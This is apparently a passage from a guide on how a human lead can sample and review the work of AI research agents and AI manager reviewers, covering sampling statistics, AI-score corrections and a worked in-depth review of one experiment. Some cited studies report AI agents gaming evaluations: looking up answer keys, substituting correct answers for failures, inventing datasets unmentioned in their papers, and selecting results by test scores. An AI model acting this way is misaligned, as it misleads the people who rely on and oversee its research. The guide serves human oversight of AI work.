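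The size of the batch has a small effect because the lead never draws the same output twice, so each review slightly reduces what is left to be uncertain about. The finite-population correction accounts for this. For a batch of *N* outputs, the standard error of the estimated defect rate, which is its typical distance from the truth, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The second square root is the correction. With 30 reviews out of 900 it equals 0.98, so the standard error drops only from 3.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The correction matters when the lead reviews a large part of the batch. To estimate the defect rate in the example week to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the lead would need 369 reviews for an endless batch but only about 262 for a batch of 900. That is still almost nine weeks of work, far more than it takes to find one defect.

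A very low review percentage can look more or less alarming than it should. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people at Anthropic review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. The estimate is based on the 50 or so flagged transcripts that people read each week and on Anthropic's report that its monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If Anthropic had drawn those 50 at random instead of picking the most worrying ones, and all 50 were clean, the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour would be about 6%, the same as for 50 clean transcripts out of 5,000.

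A clean random sample that rules out only fault rates above 6% would be informative about a common fault such as careless data handling. It would be nearly useless for a rare and dangerous one, because up to 3 million of 50 million transcripts could still contain it. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million clean random reviews. So many are needed because the behaviour is rare, not because the percentage reviewed is tiny.

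A sample also has to be large enough for each claim the lead wants to make. Suppose that three AI managers each approved 300 of the 900 outputs. Thirty reviews spread evenly over all three can be used to estimate the team's overall defect rate, but they include only 10 outputs per manager. If one manager's 10 were all sound, up to 26% of that manager's approvals could still be defective. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) used AI agents to analyse how 40 software systems rely on language models. In the two largest steps, two people independently checked a random sample of up to 40 items from each system, and a third settled their disagreements. Forty clean items from one system would limit its error rate to about 7%, while 40 from every system, 1,600 in all, would limit the average rate across systems to about 0.2%.

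AI ratings can reduce the number of human reviews needed, but they can't replace human review. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting AI ratings for every item and human ratings for a carefully designed subsample, then combining them in one estimate. In the simplest version, the researcher uses the subsample to measure how far off the AI ratings are and corrects the overall average by that amount. The paper criticises the common practice of comparing an AI judge with experts on a convenience sample and, if they agree often enough, relying on the judge alone from then on.

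The saving depends on how well the ratings predict the human verdicts. If the two correlate at *r*, the variance of the estimate falls to about 1 − *r*² of its original value. A correlation of 0.5 would let the lead review a quarter fewer outputs, though a correlation that high seems optimistic given AI managers' blind spots. But the AI manager's verdict doesn't help among the 900 approved outputs, because it is the same for all of them. The lead would need a graded rating, such as a confidence score, or a second manager's opinion.

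### Defects that come in clusters

When agents share a model, a dataset or a script, one fault can spoil every experiment in a run. A lead therefore learns less from the second output they review from that run than from the first, because they can partly predict the second verdict from the first.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If the lead reviews *m* outputs from each run, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same run, then:

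design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of reviews by the design effect gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative. By the same calculation, nine AI judges amounted to about two effective votes.

If the lead reviews all three outputs from each of 10 runs and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6. The 30 reviews therefore give about as much information as 19 independent ones. If all 30 outputs were sound, the upper limit on the defect rate would be roughly 15% instead of 9.5%.

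The *m* in the formula is the number of outputs reviewed per run, not the number it produced. If the 900 approved outputs came from 300 runs of three outputs each, and the lead drew 30 outputs at random from the whole list, very few would share a run and the design effect would be close to 1. A lead who can do only 30 reviews learns most by reviewing one output from each of 30 runs.

Reviewing whole runs can still be better, because later outputs from a run are quicker to review once the lead understands the code. If the first output takes two hours and each of the other two takes half an hour, the lead can review all three outputs from 20 runs in 60 hours. With a design effect of 1.6, these 60 outputs are equivalent to about 37 independent reviews, compared with 30 from reviewing one output per run. With these figures, reviewing whole runs is more efficient if each further output takes less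 than about 53 minutes.

The effect sizes in AutoAnalysis are also clustered. All 1,955 come from 420 papers, an average of between four and five per paper, and an agent that misreads an experiment's design may get several wrong at once. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for such dependence in their statistical model by grouping effect sizes from the same experiment. The dependence also reduces how much an audit can learn from each paper. Thirty papers contain about 140 effect sizes, but if extraction errors within a paper correlated at 0.3, checking all 140 would give about as much information as 67 independent checks.

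Clustering also helps if the lead traces each defect to its cause. In the earlier case, 30 of the 36 escaped defects come from one faulty evaluation script. A random sample of 30 outputs has a 64% chance of including at least one of the defects from that script. A lead who finds one, identifies the script and searches for every experiment that used it can remove all 30. In weeks like this, the lead would remove an average of about 19 or 20 defects instead of 1.2. So random sampling removes few defects when the defects are unrelated or when the lead fixes only the sampled outputs.

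Extrapolating from one week to the next is riskier when defects share a cause. A random sample supports an estimate for its own batch, however the defects are arranged. But if a new model version or script can change hundreds of outputs at once, a run of good weeks is weak evidence about the week after the change. Combining four weeks of samples gives a lead 120 reviews and a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, but the result is an average that may not describe any single week.

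### Acceptance sampling

After estimating the defect rate, the lead still has to decide what to do about it. Dodge and Romig developed acceptance sampling to make such decisions in factories. The inspector chooses two numbers in advance, *n* and *c*, then draws *n* items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than *c* are defective. The acceptance number *c* is unrelated to the catch rate, which is also written *c*.

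The method can be used for more than physical parts. The US Department of Defense standard *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things its plans can cover. A related international standard is ISO 2859-1, which ISO reissued in January 2026 as *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*.

Suppose that the lead in the example week adopts a plan with 30 reviews and an acceptance number of 1. The lead accepts the week's 900 approved outputs after finding zero defects or one. If 4% are defective, the chance of each is:

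- no defects: 0.96^30 = 29.4%
- one defect: 30 × 0.04 × 0.96^29 = 36.7%

The lead therefore accepts such a week 66% of the time. Repeating the calculation for other defect rates gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows the chance of acceptance at each rate. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, in NIST's statistics handbook, gives the general formula, which adds up the chances of finding zero defects, one defect and so on up to the acceptance number. The table shows points on the curves of three plans.

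| True defect rate | 30 reviews, accept on 0 defects | 30 reviews, accept on 0 or 1 | 65 reviews, accept on 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 2% | 55% | 88% | 96% |
| 4% | 29% | 66% | 74% |
| 8% | 8% | 30% | 23% |
| 10% | 4% | 18% | 10% |

A plan may reject a good batch or accept a bad one. The chance of rejecting a good batch is called the producer's risk, because the factory's supplier bears the cost, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the consumer's risk. To calculate these risks, the lead has to define good and bad batches. If a good batch is 2% defective and a bad one is 10% defective, the second plan has a producer's risk of 12% and a consumer's risk of 18%. Lowering the acceptance number to 0 cuts the consumer's risk to 4%, but the lead would then reject almost half of the good batches.

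With 30 reviews, the lead can lower one risk only by raising the other. Lowering both takes more reviews. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives customary limits of 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. The third plan in the table just meets them but takes 130 hours, more than two weeks of the lead's time. Stricter definitions of good and bad require even more reviews. In the chapter's example, a plan that accepts 97% of batches with 1% defective and only 8% of batches with 5% defective requires sampling 134 items from a batch of 1,000.

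Splitting the sample into two stages can reduce the average number of items reviewed. The chapter matches the 134-item plan with a two-stage plan that starts with 88 items and adds another 88 only if the first 88 include two or three defective ones. If 1% of the batch is defective, this plan averages about 106 items.

The published tables don't use a fixed percentage either. QCADVISOR (2023), a quality-control company, reproduces the sample sizes from the previous edition of the ISO standard. At the usual inspection level, a batch of 900 requires a sample of 80, a batch of 9,000 requires 200, and a batch of 90,000 requires 500. A batch 100 times larger therefore requires a sample only about six times larger. At a less demanding level, a batch of 900 requires a sample of 32, which is close to what the lead can manage.

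A factory can return a rejected batch or inspect every item in it, but full inspection would take a research lead too long. In the example week, reviewing the remaining 870 outputs would take 1,740 hours. The second plan rejects a week with a 4% defect rate about a third of the time, so a lead who fully inspected the outputs after each rejection would average about 325 reviews a week, or 650 hours. The response to a rejection therefore has to take less of the lead's time. For example, the lead could hold back conclusions that depend on that week's results until worker agents have rerun the experiments behind them.

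Acceptance sampling for a series of batches also assumes a steady process. ISO intends its plans for batches from one producer using one production process, and requires each producer or process to be treated separately if there are several. A week of AI research may mix model training, data cleaning and literature surveys under several managers, and the lead may replace the underlying model at any time. If the lead draws the sample at random, the operating characteristic curve still describes how the plan performs on a single batch. But the lead loses the long-run assurance that comes from applying the same plan to similar batches.

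Reviewer error affects the decision to accept a week's work more than it affects the chance of finding a defect. If a lead catches only 60% of defects, a week with a 10% defect rate appears to have a 6% rate. The second plan would then accept that week 46% of the time instead of 18%, and the example week 84% of the time instead of 66%. The lead can compensate by lowering the acceptance number or increasing the sample, but only after measuring what share of defects human reviewers miss.

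## Which outputs to review

A lead who draws 30 of the 900 approved outputs at random finds, on average, 1.2 of the 36 defective ones. Reviewing the outputs that look doubtful would find more, but the lead could not then estimate how many defects remain among the rest. Methods from survey statistics let the lead find more defects and still estimate how many remain, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

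### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the lead sorts the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The lead can group outputs by any fact recorded before the draw, such as the type of experiment or the approving manager.

Suppose the AI manager in the example week also rates its confidence in each approval. It has high confidence in 700 outputs, of which 7 are defective (1%), and lower confidence in the other 200, of which 29 are defective (14.5%). The ratings help identify which outputs are more likely to be defective, even though the manager approved all 36 defective ones.

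The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of reviews so that the estimate of the overall rate is as precise as possible. Each group gets reviews in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a defect rate *p* is √(p(1 − p)):

reviews for a group = total reviews × (size × standard deviation of the group) / (sum of size × standard deviation over all groups)

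| Manager's rating | Outputs | Defect rate | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 1% | 0.099 | 69.6 | 15 |
| Lower | 200 | 14.5% | 0.352 | 70.4 | 15 |

Verdicts on highly rated outputs are easy to predict, but these outputs are so numerous that together they add as much uncertainty to the total as the doubtful ones. The rule assumes that every review takes the same time. If reviews in one group take longer, the lead divides that group's figure by the square root of the time per review.

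The next table compares several ways to spend the 30 reviews. The standard errors include the finite-population correction.

| Reviews of high-rated and lower-rated outputs | Defects found on average | Chance of finding at least one | Standard error of the overall defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 23 and 7) | 1.2 | 71% | 3.5 points |
| 15 and 15 (Neyman) | 2.3 | 92% | 2.8 points |
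| 6 and 24 | 3.5 | 98% | 3.5 points |
| 0 and 30 | 4.4 | 99% | cannot be estimated |

Neyman allocation finds almost twice as many defects as a simple random sample and is about as precise as a simple random sample of 47. A lead who cares more about finding defects could review six highly rated outputs and 24 of the others, which would find about three times as many defects as a simple random sample, with no loss of precision.

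A lead who used all 30 reviews on the lower-rated group would find the most defects but miss the seven in the outputs that the manager rated highly. The lead would not know whether there were seven such defects or 70. These are also the defects that the manager is least able to recognise.

All of these figures depend on defect rates that the lead doesn't know in advance. If the manager's ratings did not predict defects and both groups were 4% defective, the 15–15 split would have a standard error of 4.0 points, worse than a simple random sample. The lead can estimate the rates from past weeks' reviews, but small samples make those estimates unreliable. Fifteen reviews of the highly rated group will find no defects 86% of the time. Entering a rate of zero into Neyman's formula would then give that group no reviews the following week.

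*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) addresses a similar problem, which is how often to ask an inconsistent AI judge to score the same answer. The method starts with an equal number of queries per answer, then allocates the rest using a cautious upper estimate of the variance in each answer's scores. It matched the accuracy of the closest practical alternatives with almost half the queries. A research lead can apply similar caution by assuming an error rate of, say, 2% rather than zero for a group whose sample was clean last week.

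The split also depends on the aim. Saha and colleagues wanted to limit the worst error on any single answer, which requires allocating queries in proportion to the variance instead of the standard deviation. In the example week, that rule would give 2 reviews to the highly rated group and 28 to the other. It would make sense for a lead who wanted equally precise rates for both groups and was already sure that one rate was close to 1%, which two clean reviews can't establish.

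### Weighting each find

With unequal sampling, the raw share of defective outputs in the sample is misleading. The 15–15 split finds 2.3 defects in 30 reviews on average, or 7.75%, because it over-represents the doubtful outputs. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each defect found as one divided by its probability of selection:

estimated number of defects = sum of (1 / selection probability) over the defects found

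A highly rated output has a selection probability of 15/700, so a defect found there counts as 46.7 defects. A lower-rated output has a probability of 15/200, so a defect found there counts as 13.3. On average, the sample contains 0.15 defects from highly rated outputs and 2.175 from lower-rated ones, so the average estimate is 0.15 × 46.7 + 2.175 × 13.3 = 36, the true number of defects.

In a single week the estimate can be far from 36. If the lead finds two defects among the lower-rated outputs and none among the others, the estimate is 27, or 3.0% of the 900. One more defect, in the highly rated group, would raise it to 73, or 8.1%, because each sampled output in that group represents almost 47 outputs. If the lead reviewed only six outputs in that group, a defect there would count as 117.

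The lead can still choose some outputs by judgement. Suppose the lead picks five outputs that a major decision depends on, then draws the other 25 at random from the remaining 895. The five had a selection probability of 1, so a defect among them counts once, and the others get their usual weights. This works only if the lead picks the five before seeing the draw. A lead who swaps a dull output for an interesting one afterwards no longer knows the selection probabilities, so the weights are wrong.

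### Combining AI scores with human reviews

Two confidence levels are a crude use of what an AI model could report about 900 outputs. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a separate score for every output. It is the correction described earlier for AI ratings, with the lead's verdicts as the trusted labels. If a verdict is 1 for a defective output and 0 for a sound one, and the AI score is an estimated probability of a defect, then:

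estimated defect rate = average AI score over all outputs + average of (verdict − AI score) over the reviewed outputs

For example, suppose the AI scores average 10% over all 900 outputs. The lead draws 30 at random and finds 2 defective (6.7%), while the AI scores for the same 30 average 12%. The scores were therefore 5.3 points too high in the sample, so the estimated defect rate for all 900 is 10% − 5.3%, or 4.7%. This is lower than the lead's 6.7% because the AI scores indicate that the draw happened to include more suspicious outputs than usual.

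The second term removes any bias in the AI scores, but the method has other conditions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) lists two: the labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, and the model must not have learned from the labels used to correct it. A lead who fine-tunes an AI reviewer on this week's verdicts can't also use them to correct its scores. The lead's verdicts must also be right, because the formula treats them as the truth.

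Inaccurate AI scores add noise to the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the AI score by a weight λ in both terms. With λ = 0 the estimate is the lead's average, and with λ = 1 it is the formula above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. λ is usually chosen from the same data, but a sample with one or two defects is too small for that, so a lead would do better to set it from earlier weeks' data.

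As with the earlier correction, the number of labels needed falls by about *R*², the squared correlation between scores and verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. In the example week, *R*² is only about 8% for the manager's two confidence levels, so using them only to correct a simple random sample would save two or three reviews out of 30. Using them to decide how many outputs to review at each level, as in Neyman allocation, has the same effect as 17 extra reviews.

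Dorner et al. proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were smaller. This limit may well apply to an AI manager that runs on the same model as its workers.

### A separate selection probability for each output

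Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined AI scores with unequal sampling. Each output *i* gets its own review probability π, in proportion to how uncertain the model is about it. The lead then reviews the output or not by a random draw with that probability, and computes:

estimated defect rate = average over all outputs of [score + (verdict − score) × reviewed / π]

Here *reviewed* is 1 if the lead reviewed the output and 0 if not, so unreviewed outputs contribute only their AI score. Suppose an output has a score of 0.3 and a review probability of 0.1. It contributes 0.3 if the lead does not review it, 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3 if the lead reviews it and finds it defective, and 0.3 − 0.3/0.1 = −2.7 if the lead reviews it and finds it sound. These values look odd individually, but their average is correct. It is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1 for a defective output and 0.9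 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0 for a sound one.

If π is the same for every output, the method is prediction-powered inference. The best π is proportional to the typical size of the gap between verdict and score, which is Neyman's rule applied to single outputs instead of groups. For yes-or-no verdicts, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of the score and one minus the score, so it peaks at a score of 0.5. In the best case across their experiments on opinion polls, census records and proteins, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than classical sampling.

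That figure is unlikely to hold for 30 reviews when defects are rare. The method's confidence intervals rely on large samples and would be unreliable with one or two defects. The number of reviews also varies from week to week because the lead sets only the average.

A more basic weakness is that the model may be confident and wrong. A defective output with a tiny π makes a very large contribution to the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) showed this problem in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, using survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. They trained the predictive model on very little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and sampling by those scores gave noisier estimates than sampling uniformly.

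Their remedy is to mix the two:

π = (1 − ρ) × targeted probability + ρ × uniform probability

They choose ρ between 0 and 1 to minimise the estimated variance, allowing for errors in that estimate. On the survey data, the mixture beat both targeted and uniform sampling. A lead without enough data to estimate ρ could set it to one half. An equal mix of the all-lower-rated plan and a simple random sample gives about 12 reviews to the highly rated outputs and 18 to the others. In the example week, this mix finds 2.7 defects on average with a standard error of 2.8 points, the same as Neyman's split to one decimal place.

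### Ranking outputs for review

When the only aim is to find defects, the lead can rank all outputs by risk and work down the list. How well a ranking works depends on its first 30 places, but researchers often judge rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective output ranks above a randomly chosen sound one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Gulati and Wunder (2026) showed in *Auditing the Judge* that, for a given defect rate, AUROC depends only on the share of errors caught averaged over every possible review budget, from 0% to 100%. Performance at a budget of 80% counts as much as performance at 5%. A hypothetical pair of rankings for the example week illustrates the problem:

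| Ranking | Where the 36 defective outputs are | AUROC | Defects in the first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 in the first 30, the rest scattered at random | 0.66 | 12 |
| B | Spread evenly between places 31 and 450 | 0.74 | 0 |

Ranking B has the better AUROC but is useless to a lead with 30 reviews.

Gulati and Wunder found a milder version of this in practice. Three small open models solved mathematics problems and judged their own solutions. The researchers ranked the solutions by the probability the model assigned to "yes, this is correct" and, separately, by a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For one model on school-level problems, the two rankings had similar AUROCs (0.873 for the model's judgement and 0.858 for the probe). With a budget of 5%, however, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the model's judgement caught 31%. The probe caught more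 errors at that budget in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one mathematics dataset and used it on another. Its AUROC fell every time, and the model's own judgement did better in five cases out of six. Numerical precision and answer length changed along with the dataset, so the cause is unclear. Still, a lead should test a ranking on the team's own outputs and retest it when the work changes. A lead who uses a model through a commercial interface usually can't read its activations, which the probe needs.

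A simpler signal also did well in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026). People had scored pairs of AI responses on four criteria and named an overall winner. Pan and colleagues used a fixed rule to predict the winner from the four scores, producing 26,710 verdicts. In 2,222 of these (8.3%), the scores conflicted or were so close that different reasonable weightings of the criteria gave different winners. Sending only those to a reviewer would have caught 263 of the rule's 487 errors (54%), compared with about 41 for a random selection of the same size.

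Rankings trained on past errors did about as well on these errors at that budget, and did better when the researchers also counted verdicts on pairs that people had called a tie. The equivalent in research would be an approval that depends on how the AI manager weighs, say, a large effect against a small number of runs. But people supplied the criterion scores in this study, and an AI manager's scores might all be wrong in the same direction.

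#### Risk and the value of a review

The output most likely to be defective isn't always the one most worth reviewing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by:

review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

The researchers tested it on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, after planting errors in half of the answers. With a budget of 144 reviews (20%), ranking by risk and ranking by review value selected almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum possible. But the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that could be corrected directly from the evidence, while the review-value ranking selected about 102. After review, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk ranking, compared with 72% with the review-value ranking. The gap appeared at every budget from 5% to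 40%.

These gains came from favouring easy corrections. At the 20% budget, the review-value ranking selected 93% of the altered numbers and none of the claims that overstated their scope. On the researchers' own scale, the severity of the errors left unreviewed was higher than with the risk ranking. This would serve a research lead poorly, because an overstated conclusion may do more harm than a wrong digit. The measure also doesn't count the benefit of rejecting an answer that nobody can repair, although a lead can withdraw a result without knowing how to fix it.

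A lead could leave ease of correction out of the formula. If reviews take equally long, an output with a 5% risk and 20 later experiments depending on it would then score 1.0 and come before one with a 30% risk and two dependent experiments, which would score 0.6. The estimates of risk and impact are rough, so small differences in score mean little.

### Signals of risk and importance

The ranking studies used short answers to questions whose correct answers were already known. Comparable evidence for whole experiments is scarce. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) analysed 103 papers from FARS, a system that carries out research and writes it up without human help. An automated reviewer had scored about three-quarters of the papers between 5 and 6, so the scores alone did little to distinguish them. Pal and Mueller recommend spending more human attention on borderline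 papers and on those least like the others, but they did not test whether the papers in these two groups contained more errors.

Four signals are available to most leads:

- Importance to later conclusions. The lead can count how many later experiments use an output's data, code or result. This measures the harm a defect would do, and says little about how likely one is.
- Novelty. An unfamiliar method gives the manager fewer earlier cases to compare it with. Software can measure novelty by the distance between texts, although an unusual topic may involve entirely routine code.
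- Surprising results. Leaked test data and faulty evaluation scripts often produce scores that are too good. The lead should have workers record a prediction before each run, since it is easy to find almost any result unsurprising afterwards. This signal misses defects that produce the expected answer.
- Disagreement between reviewers. Two AI managers that reach different verdicts, or one that changes its verdict when asked again, point to a doubtful output. Where managers share a blind spot, they agree and the signal is absent.

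People who run clinical trials use similar warning signs to decide which hospitals need an extra visit. Leads can also train a classifier on the outputs they have already reviewed. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out useful data for safety evaluation.

The lead can use their own records to check whether a signal predicts defects. If 10% of outputs with the signal are defective, compared with 2% of those without it, the signal is worth following. The comparison has to use outputs drawn at random within each group, or weighted to correct for how they were selected. If the lead reviews only surprising results, every defect found will be in a surprising result, and surprise will seem to be a perfect signal.

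### How much to spend on AI scores

AI scores cost money too. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Landesberg and Narayan derive the best ratio of expensive labels to cheap scores under a fixed budget:

labels / scores = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(label variance / score variance)

Label variance is the uncertainty that more labels reduce, and score variance is the uncertainty that more scores reduce. At the best ratio of labels to scores, the share of total uncertainty from having few labels equals the share of the budget spent on labels.

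In their worked example, a label costs about 16 times as much as a score, and the researchers have 1,000 scores and 50 labels. Labels take up about 44% of the spending, but the shortage of labels causes about 90% of the uncertainty. According to the formula, the best ratio is 17 labels per 100 scores, while the researchers have only 5 per 100. AI models produced both the scores and the labels in this experiment, with GPT-5 in the role of the expert.

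The choice is easier for the lead in the example week. There are only 900 approved outputs to score, and once they all have scores, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 30 human verdicts. Further spending should go to human review, unless a better scoring method would predict the verdicts much more accurately.

Landesberg and Narayan also tested whether a correction learned from one system's answers holds for another's. On programming problems, a correction learned from GPT-4o's answers overestimated GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own answers. They advise checking the correction against roughly 50 to 200 new expert labels whenever the system changes. This lead would need two to seven weeks of reviews to produce that many, so it is usually better to start a new estimate after replacing a worker's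 or manager's model.

### Sampling rejected outputs

So far the lead has sampled only approved outputs, since the team will rely on those. That is enough to estimate the 4% defect rate, but not the manager's 30% miss rate, which also depends on how many of the 100 rejected outputs were defective. The true number is 84, but a lead who reviews none of the rejections can't rule out any number from 0 to 100. Even if the lead knew that the manager had approved exactly 36 defective outputs, the miss rate could be anywhere from 26% to 100%. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences which patients get the definitive examination.

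The rejected outputs also include sound work (16 outputs in the example week). Rejecting it wastes computing time, and the team loses the findings. If the manager tends to reject results that contradict its expectations, the approved work will support those expectations more strongly than the full set of experiments does. Reviewing only approved outputs cannot reveal this bias, because each of them may be sound.

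The lead needs to review only a few rejected outputs. Neyman allocation over all 1,000 outputs gives about 12 reviews to the highly rated approvals, 12 to the lower-rated ones and 6 to the rejections. The lead then finds 1.9 escaped defects on average, compared with 2.3 when all 30 reviews go to approved work. From the six rejections, the lead can estimate that 84 outputs were correctly rejected, give or take about 15. From the approvals, the lead can estimate that 36 defects escaped, give or take about 28. The uncertainty in the first estimate alone would put the miss rate between 27% and 34%, while the uncertainty in the second alone would put it between 9% and 43%. Additional reviews would therefore improve the miss rate estimate much more if they went to approved work.

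Once the lead has measured the manager's error rates over many weeks, the number of rejections becomes informative in itself. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a related approach to AI judges, estimating how often a judge is right and wrong on a small labelled set and using those rates to correct its verdicts on a large unlabelled one. In its simplest form, the correction is:

share of defective outputs = (share rejected − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate)

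The manager in the example week rejects 10% of outputs, catches 70% of the defective ones and wrongly rejects 1.8% of the sound ones. The formula gives (10 − 1.8) / (70 − 1.8), or 12%, which is the true share of defective outputs. But if the catch rate had fallen to 50% without the lead noticing, the lead would still calculate 12% from the same rejection rate when 17% of the outputs were defective. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends this kind of correction to judges whose error rates differ between types of output. A research manager's error rates probably differ in this way too, so a lead who uses one catch rate for both data cleaning and model training may get the wrong answer for both.

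## How to review a single experiment in depth

After choosing an output, a lead has about two hours to check whether its conclusion holds. Suppose one of the 30 outputs in the example week is an experiment on teaching mathematics to a small language model. The worker agent retrained the model on 2,000 short worked solutions, then tested the original and retrained models on the same 500 questions. It reported that accuracy rose from 62% to 69% and concluded that the solutions had improved the model's reasoning. The AI manager approved the output, but the conclusion is wrong, even though every number in the write-up is accurate.

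The table gives an order for the review and one way to divide the two hours.

| Step | What the lead needs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the main claim | The write-up, without the manager's verdict | 10 |
| Trace the headline numbers | The result files and the run behind each one | 15 |
| Compare the code with the method | The exact version of the code, with all its settings | 25 |
| Read a sample of the data | Raw answers and training examples | 25 |
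| Look for discarded runs | A log of every run and every scoring | 15 |
| Rerun the experiment | The data, code and saved models | 10, plus computing time |
| Question the worker agent | The worker's conversation history | 10 |
| Record the defect | A register of earlier defects | 10 |

### The claim, the numbers and the code

The lead reads the write-up and puts its main claim into one sentence before opening the manager's verdict, because seeing the verdict first can bias a reviewer towards it. Here the claim is that short worked solutions make this model better at mathematical reasoning. The lead also lists other possible causes of a seven-point gain to check for in the later steps, such as leaked test questions, a lucky training run, or a test that puts one model at a disadvantage.

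Next, the lead opens the result files and finds 310 correct answers out of 500 for the original model and 345 for the retrained one. The lead also confirms that each file belongs to the right model, test set and run, because most of the unsupported numbers Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else. Both numbers in this experiment are correct.

Software can do much of the tracing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues about a research community of 936 agents from 35 laboratories. For 12 weeks, the agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced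 every claim they tested.

The same agents often misinterpreted their correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (returned when a service receives too many requests) as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger would not expose that mistake, because the numbers did come from the files.

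The lead then compares the code with the described method, checking which models and data it used, how it scored answers and what it left out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two automated research systems on an artificial pattern-recognition task. Both systems sometimes invented their own datasets or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in their papers. The lead needs subject knowledge to recognise other mismatches. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that was supposed to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from a common ancestor by duplication. The system instead grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it counted every gene starting with "CD" as part of one family.

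Reading code can be quick. In Maier's account, the agents founded a journal. When its referees were unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes had found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

In the mathematics experiment, the worker's code matches the method. It calls the team's shared evaluation script, which stops each answer after 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and marks an answer wrong if it contains no final result. The token limit is a default, so it appears in neither the worker's code nor the write-up, but the lead sees it in the full list of settings saved with the run. It doesn't look like a problem because it applies to both models.

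### The data, the discarded runs and the rerun

The lead draws a random sample of answers from each model, ten that the script marked wrong and five that it marked right. Three of the original model's ten sampled wrong answers stop in the middle of a calculation, compared with one of the retrained model's. The script had cut off 60 of the original model's answers before they reached a result, almost a third of the 190 it marked wrong.

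If the lead reads ten random answers from the original model that were marked wrong, there is a 98% chance that the script cut off at least one of them. With ten answers drawn from all 500, the chance is only 72%. The lead still needs to read some answers marked right, because an overly generous scoring script marks some wrong answers right. The lead also reads a few training examples and searches for test questions among them, but finds none.

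Before following up the unfinished answers, the lead checks whether the gain could be luck. The log lists four training runs, although the write-up mentions only one. One of the four crashed. The worker chose among the other three by their scores on a separate validation set, and ran only the chosen model on the 500 test questions. The worker should have mentioned this in the write-up, but it doesn't affect the conclusion.

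Scoring every version on the test questions and reporting the best would have affected the worker's conclusion. Suppose ten equally good models have test scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3 points above the average by chance. Luo and colleagues found that both of their systems used test results to choose which experiments to report, and favoured high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Submissions that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run, are another warning sign. In Chen and colleagues' study, resubmitting an unchanged method was the most common kind of cheating the monitor detected.

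The lead started a rerun with a new seed at the beginning of the review so that it would finish in time. The newly trained model scores 68.4%, close to the original result. This does not rule out a fault caused by the 512-token limit, because the rerun used the same limit. The lead therefore retests the two saved models with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which requires no retraining.

| Length limit | Original model | Retrained model | Gain |
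|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 310 of 500 (62.0%) | 345 of 500 (69.0%) | 7.0 points |
| 2,048 tokens | 348 of 500 (69.6%) | 353 of 500 (70.6%) | 1.0 point |

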